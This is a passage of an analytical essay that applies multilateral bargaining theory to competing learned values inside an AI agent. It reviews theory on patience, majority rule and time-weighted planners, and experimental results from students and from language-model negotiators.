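Miller and colleagues tested this with 240 students in Bilbao, who divided 100 tokens in groups of three. In one condition, if bargaining broke down, one player would get 60 tokens and the other two nothing. Under unanimity, the player with the fallback earned 59 tokens on average and the others 12 each. Under majority rule, the averages were 28.5 and 33. When a player without a fallback proposed under majority rule, 59% of the proposals offered tokens only to the other player without one, and 6% only to the player with the fallback. The students avoided the player with the fallback but shared more equally than the theory predicts, so having a fallback reduced that player's earnings less than predicted. With fallbacks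 of 0, 20 and 40 tokens, the player with the largest did not earn significantly less than the others.

This is indirect evidence about patience, because the players differed in their fallbacks, not in how much they lost by waiting. *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection* treats the two differences as comparable, since a party with more patience or a better fallback must be offered more for its vote. But when parties differ only in patience, an immediate agreement never leaves anyone worse off than permanent disagreement would. Miller and colleagues show that when fallbacks differ, a majority may pass a deal that leaves even its supporters worse off than if talks had broken down.

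Majority rule can also make the parties settle too soon. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, studied bargaining in which the sum to be divided may change from round to round. If it is likely to grow, the parties may gain as a group by waiting. The theory predicts that they will wait under unanimity but may not under majority rule, because a party that turns down a deal today could be left out of the coalition that makes one tomorrow. A laboratory experiment supported both predictions, although behaviour under majority rule differed considerably from the exact figures predicted. In the orchard example, a majority of the values might commit the planner to a plan before a weather forecast arrived, even if the values had reason to wait for it.

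### Many possible divisions

The 83% and 31% figures both assume stationary strategies. If the values can respond to earlier offers, unanimity no longer guarantees the patient value anything. *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) sketches Shaked's classic result that any division can be an equilibrium when three players must agree unanimously and have a common discount factor of at least one half.

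The argument does not need equal discount factors, so it also covers the orchard agent. Suppose the three values expect a division that gives the tree value 10% and the others 45% each, but the tree value proposes 20% for itself and 40% for each of the others. When a proposer asks for more than its expected share, the values switch to a new expectation, under which one responder that was offered less than half gets full control in the next round. Here that might be the fruit value. Full control one round later is worth 90% to it now, so it refuses the 40%. The tree value gets nothing, so it would have done better to propose the expected division. The same kind of punishment deters any value from departing from the new expectation.

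With three parties, a proposer that asks for more than its share always leaves at least one of the others with less than half, so there is someone to reward for refusing. The proposer in a two-party game may be offering the only responder too much for it to gain by refusing.

Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017), in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, prove that sufficiently patient players can, in equilibrium, unanimously accept any possible division at once, even if their strategies use information only from the current and previous rounds. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Majoritarian Bargaining* (2018) shows that with three players under majority rule, any division that gives everyone something can also be an equilibrium for some discount factor, and that delays of any length are possible.

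There is still an argument for stationary strategies. *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* cites a result by Chatterjee and Sabourian that players who dislike complexity lose nothing by restricting themselves to such strategies. Learned values that are little more than habits might well keep no record of refused offers, but they would also be poor at the forecasting that determines how much each must be offered for its vote.

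### Which rule a planner resembles

A planner works like a unanimity rule if any value can block any plan and make the others wait. Lee and colleagues' logarithmic pool multiplies the values' probabilities, so any value can block an outcome by giving it zero probability. But the planner can then move on to another outcome at once, and without a harmful delay, patience gives a value no bargaining power.

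A planner works like majority rule if it adopts a plan as soon as enough active values support it. Mixed rules are also possible, such as one that gives only one value a veto. The same calculation works there, because Eraslan and McLennan (2013), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining*, prove that stationary expected shares are unique whichever coalitions can pass a proposal.

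| Which plans pass | Tree value | Fruit value | Cash value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| Any two must agree | 31% | 34% | 34% |
| The tree value and one other must agree | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| The fruit value and one other must agree | 13% | 73% | 14% |

Patience helps a value much more if that value has a veto. A tree value with the only veto would expect 73% if its discount factor were 0.90 like the others', and its patience adds another 23 points. If the fruit value has the only veto, the tree and cash values compete to be its partner, and the tree value's patience again leaves it slightly behind.

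Shard theory most readily suggests a third rule, in which the planner adds up the values' weighted bids and takes the plan with the highest total. No value has to consent and none can make the others wait, so a value gains nothing from being willing to hold out. Discounting can still affect how strongly a value bids for a plan. Whether two weak bids outweigh a strong one depends on the weights. No experiment appears to have established which of these rules, if any, a trained planner follows.

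Since many values are active only in certain contexts, the number of parties can change from one decision to the next. Suppose the cash value is active only on market days, two active values are enough to pass a plan, and the values bargain over each decision separately. On non-market days, only the tree and fruit values are active, so both must agree, and the tree value's expected share of control is about 91%. On market days, its expected share is 31%. If something distracts the agent from the trees altogether, the fruit and cash values divide control between them. An observer who saw the agent only on non-market days would greatly overestimate the power of its long-run value.

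Changes in membership also affect how large a share a value must be offered for its vote. A value that will be inactive in the next round has nothing to gain by refusing an offer, however patient it is. If it foresees this, it should accept a very small share while it is still active.

Context can also make it predictable which value will propose next. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, show that this can make patience irrelevant. They consider equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the current situation, not on the details of past play. Suppose a proposal needs *q* votes, fewer than all of them, and in every round the parties can rule out at least *q* of themselves as the next proposer. The first proposer then gets the whole pie, whatever the discount factors. With three values and two votes needed, this condition requires the values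 to know exactly which of them will propose next.

Suppose the fruit value proposes today, and every value knows that the cash value will propose tomorrow, which is market day. All three expect tomorrow's proposer to take everything, so the tree value would get nothing by refusing today's plan. It therefore accepts a plan that gives it nothing, and its vote and the fruit value's are enough to pass the plan over the cash value's objection. Tomorrow's proposer could do the same to the others, so the expectation is self-confirming.

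The result needs both majority rule and a predictable next proposer. In Rubinstein's alternating offers everyone knows who will propose next but the responder has to agree, while in the basic Baron-Ferejohn model a majority is enough but nobody knows who will propose next. Under majority rule, the current proposer can take nearly everything if the parties are nearly certain who will propose next.

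Ali and colleagues point out that this equilibrium requires little of the players. The proposer asks for everything and a bare majority agrees, with or without a deadline. In the three-value example, each proposer must instead randomise at carefully adjusted frequencies. If reinforcement produced habits that resembled the outcome of bargaining, the simpler pattern would probably be easier to learn. Control would then go to whichever value the context prompted to propose first, and a long-run value would gain more from being active at the right moment than from being patient.

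## Theory of long agreements: early control traded for late control

So far, the values have bargained over a single division of control. But an agent plans repeatedly, so its values can also trade control at one time for control at another. Because the two values discount differently, the short-run value can give up some of its later control for more control now. Both values gain from this trade, even if neither has an advantage in bargaining.

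### A trade from equal claims

Suppose each step lasts one month, and each of the orchard agent's two values starts with a claim to half of the control at every step, forever. In most earlier examples, a value's payoff equaled its share of control. Here the payoff is the logarithm of the share, so extra control is worth less to a value that already has a lot. To keep bargaining power out of the example, suppose the values trade control at market prices that neither can influence, with a separate price for each step.

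For a value with discount factor *d* and a share *x* at step *t*, a little more control at that step is worth d^t/x per unit. The value spends its budget best when this benefit is in the same proportion to the price at every step, which means spending an amount proportional to d^t on step *t*. These amounts have to add up to the whole budget, so the value spends a fraction (1 − d)·d^t on each step. The long-run value therefore spends 1% of its budget on the first step, and the short-run value spends 10%. Their budgets are equal, because their starting claims are. At step *t*, the long-run value's share is

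xₜ = 0.01 · 0.99^t / (0.01 · 0.99^t + 0.10 · 0.90^t).

The long-run value's share is about 9% at the start, reaches half near step 24 and is about 92% at step 50. Its ratio to the short-run value's share starts at 1 to 10 and grows by 10% at every step, because the ratio of their discount factors is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1.

Both values do much better under this schedule than they would by keeping half the control throughout. Discounted at each value's own rate, the schedule is as good as a constant 67% share of control for the long-run value and a constant 75% share for the short-run value. The trade can help both this much because they discount the future so differently. Control at step 50 trades for only about 6% as much control at the start.

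If payoffs equaled shares, the trade would be more abrupt. The short-run value would have sole control of the planner for about 23 steps, and the long-run value would have sole control after that.

Bargaining power could change the starting ratio, but the ratio would still grow by a tenth at every step. Even if the long-run value started with a millionth of the control, it would reach half after about 145 steps. The growth per month depends on the difference between the two monthly discount rates, so dividing each month into a million steps would leave the schedule almost unchanged.

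The patience thesis instead predicts that the long-run value gets about 92% of control from the outset, as in Rubinstein's model. Under the trade, it gives up most of its control at first and takes more than four years to reach that share. If a long-run value's control grew slowly from a low level, that would suggest a trade across time more than a bargain won by patience.

### Weights that shrink with time

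A planner that weighs the two values against each other can produce the same schedule. If it maximises w₁·ln x + w₂·ln(1 − x), it chooses x = w₁/(w₁ + w₂), so each value's share of control equals its share of the total weight. To reproduce the trade, it starts with weights in the ratio 1 to 10 and multiplies each weight by that value's discount factor at every step.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, prove that a planner of this kind can keep to its plans only if the weights shrink in this way. Suppose a value has weight *w* today and discount factor *d*. Today's planner gives that value's payoff at a point *t* + 1 steps ahead a weight of w·d^(t+1). Tomorrow, the same payoff is only *t* steps ahead, and its weight is w′·d^t, where w′ is the value's new weight. The planner ranks the remaining plans in the same order on both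 days only if w′ is proportional to w·d for every value. After τ steps, value *i*'s share of the total weight must therefore be

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ(0)·dᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)·dⱼ^τ.

Alternatively, the planner can keep the weights constant and judge the future by the same standard at every date, which Millner and Heal call time invariance. This preserves the impatient party's influence, but the planner will sometimes overturn its own plans. When discount factors differ and more than one party has influence, the planner cannot both keep the weights constant and always stick to its plans. Millner and Heal consider constant weights a poor model for a lasting group such as a family, and a more plausible one for successive generations that each make their own decisions. The values in an orchard agent resemble a family if they persist, but if a learned agent's values keep changing, they may be more like successive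 generations.

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, derive the drift for many kinds of payoff in a group that shares its income efficiently. If total income is constant, a member's consumption rises while that member's discount rate is below the group's. The group's rate is an average of the members' rates, with more weight on members who tolerate larger swings in consumption. With logarithmic payoffs, each member's weight is its share of the income, so the group becomes more patient as the patient members' shares grow. The orchard agent's planner would discount the next step by about 9% at the start and by less than 2% at step 50.

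Control changes hands faster when the members tolerate fluctuations more. In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, two members have discount rates of 20% and 5% and hardly mind fluctuations. After about nine periods, the group's discount rate falls steeply from near 20% to near 5%.

A fairly patient party still loses in the long run to a more patient one. Suppose the orchard agent also has a third value with a discount factor of 0.95, and all three values start with equal claims. The third value starts with 31% of the control and peaks at about 48% around step 27. Its share then falls as the long-run value's share grows. Gollier and Zeckhauser find the same rise and fall in a large population with an average discount rate of 5%. Consumption rises and then falls for members with rates below 7.5%, and falls from the start for less patient members.

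Economists have long expected the most patient people to end up with the most wealth. The Ramsey conjecture, from 1928, holds that if families lived forever and discounted the future at different rates, society would settle into two classes, with the thrifty having all they could want and the others living at bare subsistence. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version in which the most patient household ends up owning all the capital. The other households still have their wages to live on, because they can't borrow against future wages. A short-run value might likewise keep some control indefinitely if it couldn't trade that control away, for instance because certain situations always triggered its habits.

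Newcomers can also prevent the most patient agents from taking over completely. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy in which new agents keep arriving with no wealth. If capital and labour can replace each other in production, the economy may settle with the most patient agents owning everything, or with less patient agents also holding capital. Similarly, if an agent keeps learning new short-run values, its long-run values might never gain full control, though nobody appears to have worked out this case.

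### Planners with several discount factors

The same problem arises in research on automated planning, though it isn't described there as bargaining. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which an agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. If the agent has one discount factor and there are finitely many states and actions, it doesn't need to track time, because some stationary policy, which always responds to a given state in the same way, does at least as well as any other policy.

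*Mixed Criteria*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, reviews problems that add up rewards with different discount factors, such as a short-term goal and a long-term goal whose factor is close to 1. Their earlier paper, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, shows that sometimes no stationary policy, even a randomized one, comes close to the best result. With finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy still exists that changes with time at first and becomes stationary from some date on. The planner can find it by treating the current time as part of the state.

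In the logarithmic example, the short-run value's share never quite reaches zero. But if the planner can only prune or pick, the short-run value's weight eventually becomes so small that it can only break ties between options the long-run value ranks equally.

A planner could also maximise one value's total payoff while guaranteeing the other a minimum. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* covers such problems when the objective and each guarantee have their own discount factors. If any policy can meet the guarantees, there is again an optimal policy that becomes stationary after some step. Before that step it may need to randomise, but this adds at most as many actions in total as there are guarantees.

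A planner with neither a clock nor a memory can do very badly. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5 to an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 to an objective with a factor of 0.9. The agent judges each plan by the sum of the two discounted totals.

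| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the next day the agent faces the same totals, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no way of combining objectives based only on the current state avoids this kind of problem in general. The proof makes the reasonable assumptions that the combined preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility, are indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is, don't change between making a plan and carrying it out, and give every objective some influence. Together, these assumptions imply that the combined discount factor equals each objective's own, which is impossible if the objectives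 discount differently.

Pitis fixes this by making the weights depend on the past: after every step, each objective's weight is multiplied by its own discount factor. If both weights start at 1, then after one day of play the weight of play is 0.5 and that of work is 0.9. Playing for another day before starting work now scores 2.68, and starting work at once scores 2.70, so the agent goes to work as planned. This is Millner and Heal's shrinking rule again, and the planner has to store only one extra number per objective. A count of the steps since the start is enough if the discount factors are constant, but the planner has to keep a running record if discounting depends on what the agent does.

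Weights can also shift because the parties disagree about the facts, regardless of how patient they are. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that is about to divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. In effect, they bet on the colour, and the robot prioritises the winner's interests.

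Critch proves that every efficient policy works like such a bet. The machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability the party had assigned to what the machine observed. After a red reading, Alice's weight grows ninefold relative to Bob's. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change.

Critch's weights apply to a party's payoff over the whole history, which may already include discounting, so they need not conflict with the shrinking weights. Millner and Heal show that fixed weights on discounted lifetime payoffs lead to the same choices as shrinking weights on the payoffs still ahead.

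Discounting shifts control towards the patient party on a schedule that both parties know in advance. Beliefs shift control towards the party that predicts better, and each party expects to gain from this. If the orchard agent's values differed in both respects, the two effects would multiply. For example, if the fruit value's forecasts had assigned the observed weather ten times the probability that the tree value's forecasts did, this would cancel about 24 steps of drift towards the tree value.

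### The motive to break the agreement

The short-run value gains from the trade by its own discounting. At the start, it places only about half a percent of its total weight on everything from step 50 onwards, so it gives up control over those steps for little in return. By step 50, it has already used the early control it gained and still has to hand over nearly all the control that remains.

| Step | Short-run value's share at that step | Constant share as good for it as the rest of the deal |
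|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 75% |
| 12 | 76% | 53% |
| 24 | 50% | 28% |
| 36 | 24% | 12% |
| 50 | 8% | 3% |

From step 14 on, the short-run value would do better under a permanent even split, although it still has 72% of the control at that point. It would do better still under a new trade from equal claims, because it would start again with 91%. This incentive to break the deal doesn't depend on present bias or a change in preferences. The value's discount rate stays constant, and the incentive was predictable at the outset.

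The long-run value has no such motive to break the deal, since its prospects under the deal only improve with time. But it bears the risk, because it gives up early control and has to wait years for control in return. If it expects the short-run value to break the deal, it does better to keep its half of the early control and not trade. The trade therefore depends on something that can hold the short-run value to its promise, such as a commitment or enforcement. Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that members can commit to their plans at the start.

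Game theory gives little reason to expect such deals to enforce themselves. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) studies two players with different discount factors who play the same game repeatedly. Both can gain by trading payoffs across time. Yet many of these trades can't be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are, even though they would give both players at least as much overall as each could guarantee alone.

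Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, find a similar obstacle when players prefer good periods to be grouped together, and bad periods likewise. Making up for short-term losses with later gains is then inefficient, and many efficient outcomes become impossible to sustain. They also show that sufficiently patient players can keep to a plan that never leaves any player worse off than that player could ensure alone.

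The orchard agent's schedule fails this condition if the short-run value can secure any control by refusing to cooperate, because that value's share under the schedule falls towards zero. If refusing would give it a permanent 5%, it would gain by refusing from step 46 on.

If the planner divides control afresh at every step, control doesn't shift towards the more patient values over time. Values that settle each month's control separately can't trade early control for later control, so the long-run value's share stays at the level bargaining sets.

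Alternatively, the planner might draw up a new complete schedule every month, always starting from the same weights. Each schedule would give the long-run value 9% now and much more later, but the planner would replace the schedule before the larger share came due. This is much like Pitis's agent, which keeps planning to work tomorrow. The long-run value would get 9% forever, far less than the half it would have kept without the trade.

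Pitis does not think an agent should follow its original plan forever, because the preferences it started with would then control every later moment. One compromise is to reset the weights after a fixed number of steps. If the orchard agent's planner did this every 24 steps, or two years, the long-run value's share of control would climb from 9% to 47%, drop back to 9% and start again, never reaching half. If the agreement accounted for the resets and traded control only within each two-year stretch, equal claims would give the long-run value 30% at the start of a stretch and 79% at the end.

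Pitis prefers a smoother method called historical discounting, in which the weights move slightly back towards their original levels at every step. In the orchard agent, even a small correction would stop most of the drift. If the planner uses the higher of the two discount factors as its own, which is one of the options Pitis mentions, the long-run value's share levels off at half when the weights move 1% of the way back at each step, and at about 21% when they move 5%.

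## Controlled experiments with people and language models

The theory so far assumes bargainers that reason correctly about every later round and care only about their own payoff. Experiments can check whether patience still helps when people or language models do the bargaining. The experiments below pair two parties at a time, so they test the alternating-offers model and provide no evidence about majority rule.

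Patience is hard to study in a laboratory because an experimenter can't assign discount factors. Comparing naturally patient people with impatient ones is also unreliable, since the two groups may differ in other ways, such as their attitudes to risk.

### Waiting a week or a month for payment

Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, avoided this problem by giving similar people different waiting times. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargain in pairs over $50 by alternating offers. The bargaining took place in one session, but each rejected offer delayed the payment from any later deal by a week for "weekly bargainers" and a month for "monthly bargainers". If a pair agreed in the third round, the weekly bargainer was paid after two weeks and the monthly bargainer after two months. Each rejection also carried a 25% chance that the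 game would end with nothing for either side.

Waiting times were assigned at random, and both sides knew both waiting times. The monthly bargainer has to wait longer after a rejection, so the weekly bargainer should have the stronger position, whether people discount the future at a constant rate or with a present bias. Each student played ten games against changing opponents and was paid for one game chosen at random.

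The experiment had three treatments. The first paired weekly bargainers with monthly bargainers. The second did the same but delayed every payment by an extra week, so even an immediate agreement paid nothing that day. The third paired ordinary weekly bargainers with weekly bargainers whose payments were all delayed by an extra week.

| Pairing (side with the predicted advantage first) | Students | Average share demanded in first proposals | First proposals that were equal splits |
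|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly against monthly | 118 | 54.1% and 52.1% | 38.6% and 57.0% |
| Weekly against monthly, all payments a week later | 116 | 53.2% and 53.2% | 45.4% and 43.5% |
| Postponed weekly against ordinary weekly | 114 | 53.3% and 51.9% | 38.7% and 47.8% |

When weekly bargainers faced monthly ones, they demanded more and were much less likely to propose an equal split. Kim and colleagues compared the whole range of demands as well as the averages, and found that a difference this clear would very rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001). The evidence is weaker if each session counts as a single observation for each side, which leaves 12 data points and a p-value of 0.055.

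The difference grew with experience, from less than one percentage point in the first five games to about three in the last five, but it stayed below 3.5% of the money. Equal splits made up 45% of first proposals across the three treatments, which left little room for patience to have an effect.

Weekly bargainers did not clearly earn more by demanding more than an equal split. Monthly bargainers accepted 95.5% of the equal splits that weekly bargainers proposed, but only 72% of all the weekly bargainers' first proposals. According to Kim and colleagues, weekly bargainers could have expected at least $23.88 per game if they had always proposed an equal split, but they averaged $23.76. The deals they reached favoured them, but rejections offset the gain.

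### How large the effect should have been

The theory gives no exact prediction here, because nobody knows how steeply each student discounts. For a sense of scale, suppose everyone's money loses 1% of its value per week of waiting, or about 4% per month. Without the termination risk, Rubinstein's formula would give the weekly bargainer about 80% of the money, whoever proposed first.

With the 25% termination risk, the weekly bargainer should demand only 60% when proposing, and the monthly bargainer 55%. The predicted difference is about five percentage points, compared with two in the experiment. In this example, the termination risk removes most of the advantage even without any concern for fairness.

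If money instead lost 5% of its value per week, the two demands should be 69% and 51%. The observed difference would be only about a ninth of the predicted one. The theory's error in predicting the size of the effect therefore depends on the discount rate assumed for the students, but the direction of the effect matches the theory in either case.

### When nobody can have the money today

The patience advantage was no longer statistically significant when every payment came a week later. Both sides demanded 53.2% on average, although a rejection still delayed payment by a week for one side and a month for the other.

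Ordinary present bias does not explain this. If the students discounted by 1% a week and also valued any delayed payment at only 90% of an immediate one, postponing all payments should have slightly increased the difference between the weekly and monthly demands, from 4.3 points to 4.7. The difference could have shrunk if people's impatience fades gradually with delay, because waits that start a week from now would then matter less.

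Kim and colleagues read this treatment as weak support for a patience advantage. Among proposals that demanded more than half, weekly bargainers demanded significantly more than monthly bargainers. They also rejected 8% of the equal splits they were offered, compared with 2% for monthly bargainers. The extra week may have made the difference in waiting times less noticeable, or made people more generous.

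In the remaining treatment, a rejection delayed payment to both sides by one week, but all of one side's payments came an extra week late. That side demanded more, and the difference was again highly significant. If both sides had discounted at a steady rate, they should have demanded the same amount. The result fits the theory, in which present bias weakens only a party that could be paid immediately.

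There are two reasons for caution. First, an equal split in this treatment pays one side sooner than the other, so some students may have thought the side that waited deserved more. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, since few ordinary weekly bargainers offered their opponents more than half. Second, when the researchers asked some of the students to choose between earlier and later payments, the average answers showed no present bias, so the postponed bargainers may have been exploiting a bias they only expected in others.

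### Patience that opponents can see

The earliest experiment with real waiting for payment found no effect. Manzini (2001), in *Time Preferences*, first measured how steeply people discounted and then had them play a bargaining game of up to two rounds. According to Kim and colleagues, an immediate agreement paid out the next day and a later one after a month. The first proposer learned the opponent's measured discount factor before making an offer.

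The offers had almost no relation to the opponents' discount factors, though in theory this information should have decided them. The second player could take everything in the last round, so someone who valued money a month later at 90% should have been offered about 90%, and someone who valued it at 70% about 70%. Manzini also ran a conventional version in which delay cost money directly, and there the cost did affect how people bargained.

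The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues also measured the time preferences of 228 of their students after the bargaining. Those who discounted less tended to demand more, but the relationship was very weak and mostly not significant, and about 40% of them gave answers that didn't allow an estimate. People responded to the publicly known difference in waiting times. A month is obviously longer than a week, whereas a measured discount factor is an unfamiliar number and may not be accurate.

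This is a problem for the patience thesis, because the values inside an agent have no publicly known waiting times. A patient value gains from its patience only if the other value responds to it. Repetition might produce such a response, as it seems to have done when weekly bargainers faced monthly ones. But experience did not always strengthen the effects of delay. When postponed weekly bargainers faced ordinary ones, the difference between their demands fell from two points in the first five games to less than one point in the last five.

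### What a shrinking pie leaves out

Most bargaining experiments replace waiting with a "shrinking pie", in which each rejection reduces how much money a share is worth. With a factor of 0.6, half of a $10 pie is worth $5 in the first round and $3 in the second. The experimenter can give the two sides different factors and pays everyone at the end of the session.

This gives exact control over the loss from delay, but Kim and colleagues argue that it imitates impatience poorly, because calculating what a later share would be worth is psychologically very different from disliking a wait. A constant factor also builds in steady discounting, so the experiment can't reveal a present bias. Some experiments replace discounting with a risk that the game will end, but both sides face the same risk, so it can't make one more patient than the other.

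Shrinking-pie experiments have usually found weak effects or none. In the best-known one, Ochs and Roth (1989) found that offers hardly responded to the discount factors or the number of rounds. Heggedal and McKay (2024), whom Kim and colleagues cite in support of their own results, repeated parts of that experiment with students in Oslo and Copenhagen. Heggedal and McKay also ran versions with delayed payments and an online version in which rounds were a week apart.

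| Cost of delay | What changed | Predicted first offer | Average first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking pie | Responder's factor rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 40% to 60% | 42.3% to 45.4% |
| Delayed payment | Responder's wait falls from a month to a week | 84% to 87% | 46.4% to 49.5% |
| Shrinking pie | Two possible rounds become three | 40% to 16% | 42.3% to 43.4% |
| Delayed payment | Two possible rounds become three | 84% to 11% | 46.4% to 44.5% |
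| A week between rounds | Two possible rounds become three | 89% to 10% | 45.6% to 44.4% |

Making the responder more patient raised the average offer by about three points under both methods. The theory predicted a rise of 20 points under one method and about three under the other. People may therefore have noticed which change favoured the responder without adjusting much for its size. Even this is uncertain, since only two of the four statistical tests found a significant difference under each method.

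Adding a third round should have reduced the offers sharply, because it lets the first proposer also make the last proposal. None of the three methods produced a detectable effect. Either people don't reason back from the deadline, or they do but don't act on what they conclude.

In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007) gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. Opening proposals tended to differ from the agreement in the previous period, and a simple model of short-sighted adjustment predicted the direction of the change rather well. To predict its size, the researchers had to add a tendency to refuse unfair offers to the model.

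Reinforcement might produce something closer to this short-sighted adjustment in shards than to full equilibrium reasoning. A shard that couldn't forecast later rounds might still demand slightly more after an easy deal and slightly less after a refusal that left it worse off. If so, the division would depend partly on where it started, and an advantage from patience might take many rounds to appear.

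### Language models with discount factors in their instructions

A language model can bargain with whatever discount factor its instructions specify. This resembles an extreme case of a shrinking pie, because the factor is only a number in a payoff formula and the model does not have to wait.

In *STRIDE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) listed poor mathematics and weak long-range planning among the limitations of models such as GPT-4. Adding a memory and calculation tools improved the models' decisions in several settings, including price negotiations between a buyer and a seller. The tools could do the backward reasoning that the bargaining theory requires, so the results are limited evidence of how a model bargains unaided.

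Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine newer models without such tools. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The study covers 9,840 negotiations, including a main set of 2,160 in which each model bargained against a copy of itself.

A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The seller produced each unit for $30 and the buyer could resell it for $60, but only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. Their instructions stated both discount factors and explained how delay would reduce their payoffs, but did not specify what to offer.

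| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share | Rounds to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% | 2.82 |

The more patient side gained when the difference in patience was large. The buyer's share was about 31 points higher when only the seller was very impatient than when only the buyer was, while the theory predicts a difference of about 78 points. When the buyer's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the buyer's share barely changed, although the theory predicts that it would halve.

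These effects are still far larger than those among students, although the settings are too different to compare directly. The models faced much bigger differences in patience and no 25% risk of termination. The same pattern appeared when the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other. The buyer got 81% when the seller was impatient and 46% when the buyer was.

Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of the division. It accounts for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the four factors in their main analysis explain. But those factors together explain only about 15% of all the variation, so patience explains about 14%. The analysis leaves out which company made the model, although the buyer's share varied greatly by company. It averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Qwen3-Max, it was 91%.

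The models also took longer to agree than the theory predicts. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but needed 2.98 rounds on average. Ideal bargainers would have averaged 1.25, occasionally needing a second round because of the buyer's private information. After discounting, the deals preserved 66% of the best possible joint gain, compared with 96% in theory. Bargainers in Rubinstein's equilibrium agree immediately, but the language models often delayed, which left both sides with less.

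Liang and Xu also ran negotiations with discounting removed from the instructions and the payoffs, and compared them with the negotiations in which both sides had a discount factor of 0.9. Without discounting, bargaining lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, but the buyer's average share did not change significantly (51.5% to 54.1%). Because both sides were equally patient in this comparison, it can't show whether removing discount factors would remove the advantage of patience.

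Much of the division seems to have come from something other than discounting. Without discounting, Rubinstein's theory no longer predicts a single division, yet the buyers' share stayed within seven points of its earlier level for eight of the nine models. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose buyers went from 20% to 45%. The companies also kept the same order, with Alibaba's models most favourable to buyers and OpenAI's least. The order changed in another test, where discounting applied but the models could exchange only numbers. Alibaba's models still favoured buyers most, at about 67%, but buyers did better with OpenAI's models (52%) than with Google's (46%). With Qwen3-Max, buyers got 91 or 92% with or without messages and with or without discounting. At least some bargaining habits therefore seem to depend neither on persuasion nor on a stated penalty for delay.

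Another test treated patience as a setting that a firm can choose for its language model. In Rubinstein's model, a firm could never gain by making its bargainer less patient. Sellers fitted this prediction when the firm's real discount factor was 0.9, with the highest setting giving the best average result for all nine language models. But five of the nine did better on average as buyers with a lower setting, probably because reducing the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.7 barely reduced the buyer's share and brought agreement sooner.

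### Separate bargainers and values in one agent

In all these experiments, the bargainers were separate parties. Each could understand an offer, refuse it and make another, and usually knew something about how much the other side would lose by waiting. The people already had an interest in the money before the experiment, while a language model with a factor of 0.4 was following an instruction to treat delay as a loss. Neither kind of experiment shows that a learned value with a short horizon would behave like an impatient bargainer, or that it could refuse an offer.

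The tendency towards equal splits may not carry over either. Students may propose half because they care about fairness or because they expect others to reject anything less. There is no obvious reason for fairness to affect bargaining among values inside an agent, and it may be unclear what an equal split of control would be. Without a norm of equal splits, patience might have a larger effect inside an agent than among students.

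A habit learned in training could take the norm's place, however. The different habits of the companies' models suggest that training can produce a lasting tendency towards a particular division, sometimes a very unequal one. In an orchard agent, the usual division between the tree and fruit values might come from whatever happened to earn reward early in training. If each value then accepted its usual share and refused less often, patience might change the division only slightly, as it did among the students.

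All nine language models produced more even divisions than the theory predicts when the two sides differed in patience. They may have picked up this norm from human writing, which is full of advice about fair deals and splitting the difference, so the result does not show that artificial bargainers converge on equality by themselves. A reinforcement learner trained only to tend an orchard would not have encountered that advice.

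## Evidence from human self-control

People are a closer comparison, because a person's short-run and long-run motives share one body and one series of decisions. Several theories describe self-control as a game between parts of a person, or between the same person at different times. None of these theories attributes the patient side's success to its ability to wait.

### Ainslie's bargaining between moments

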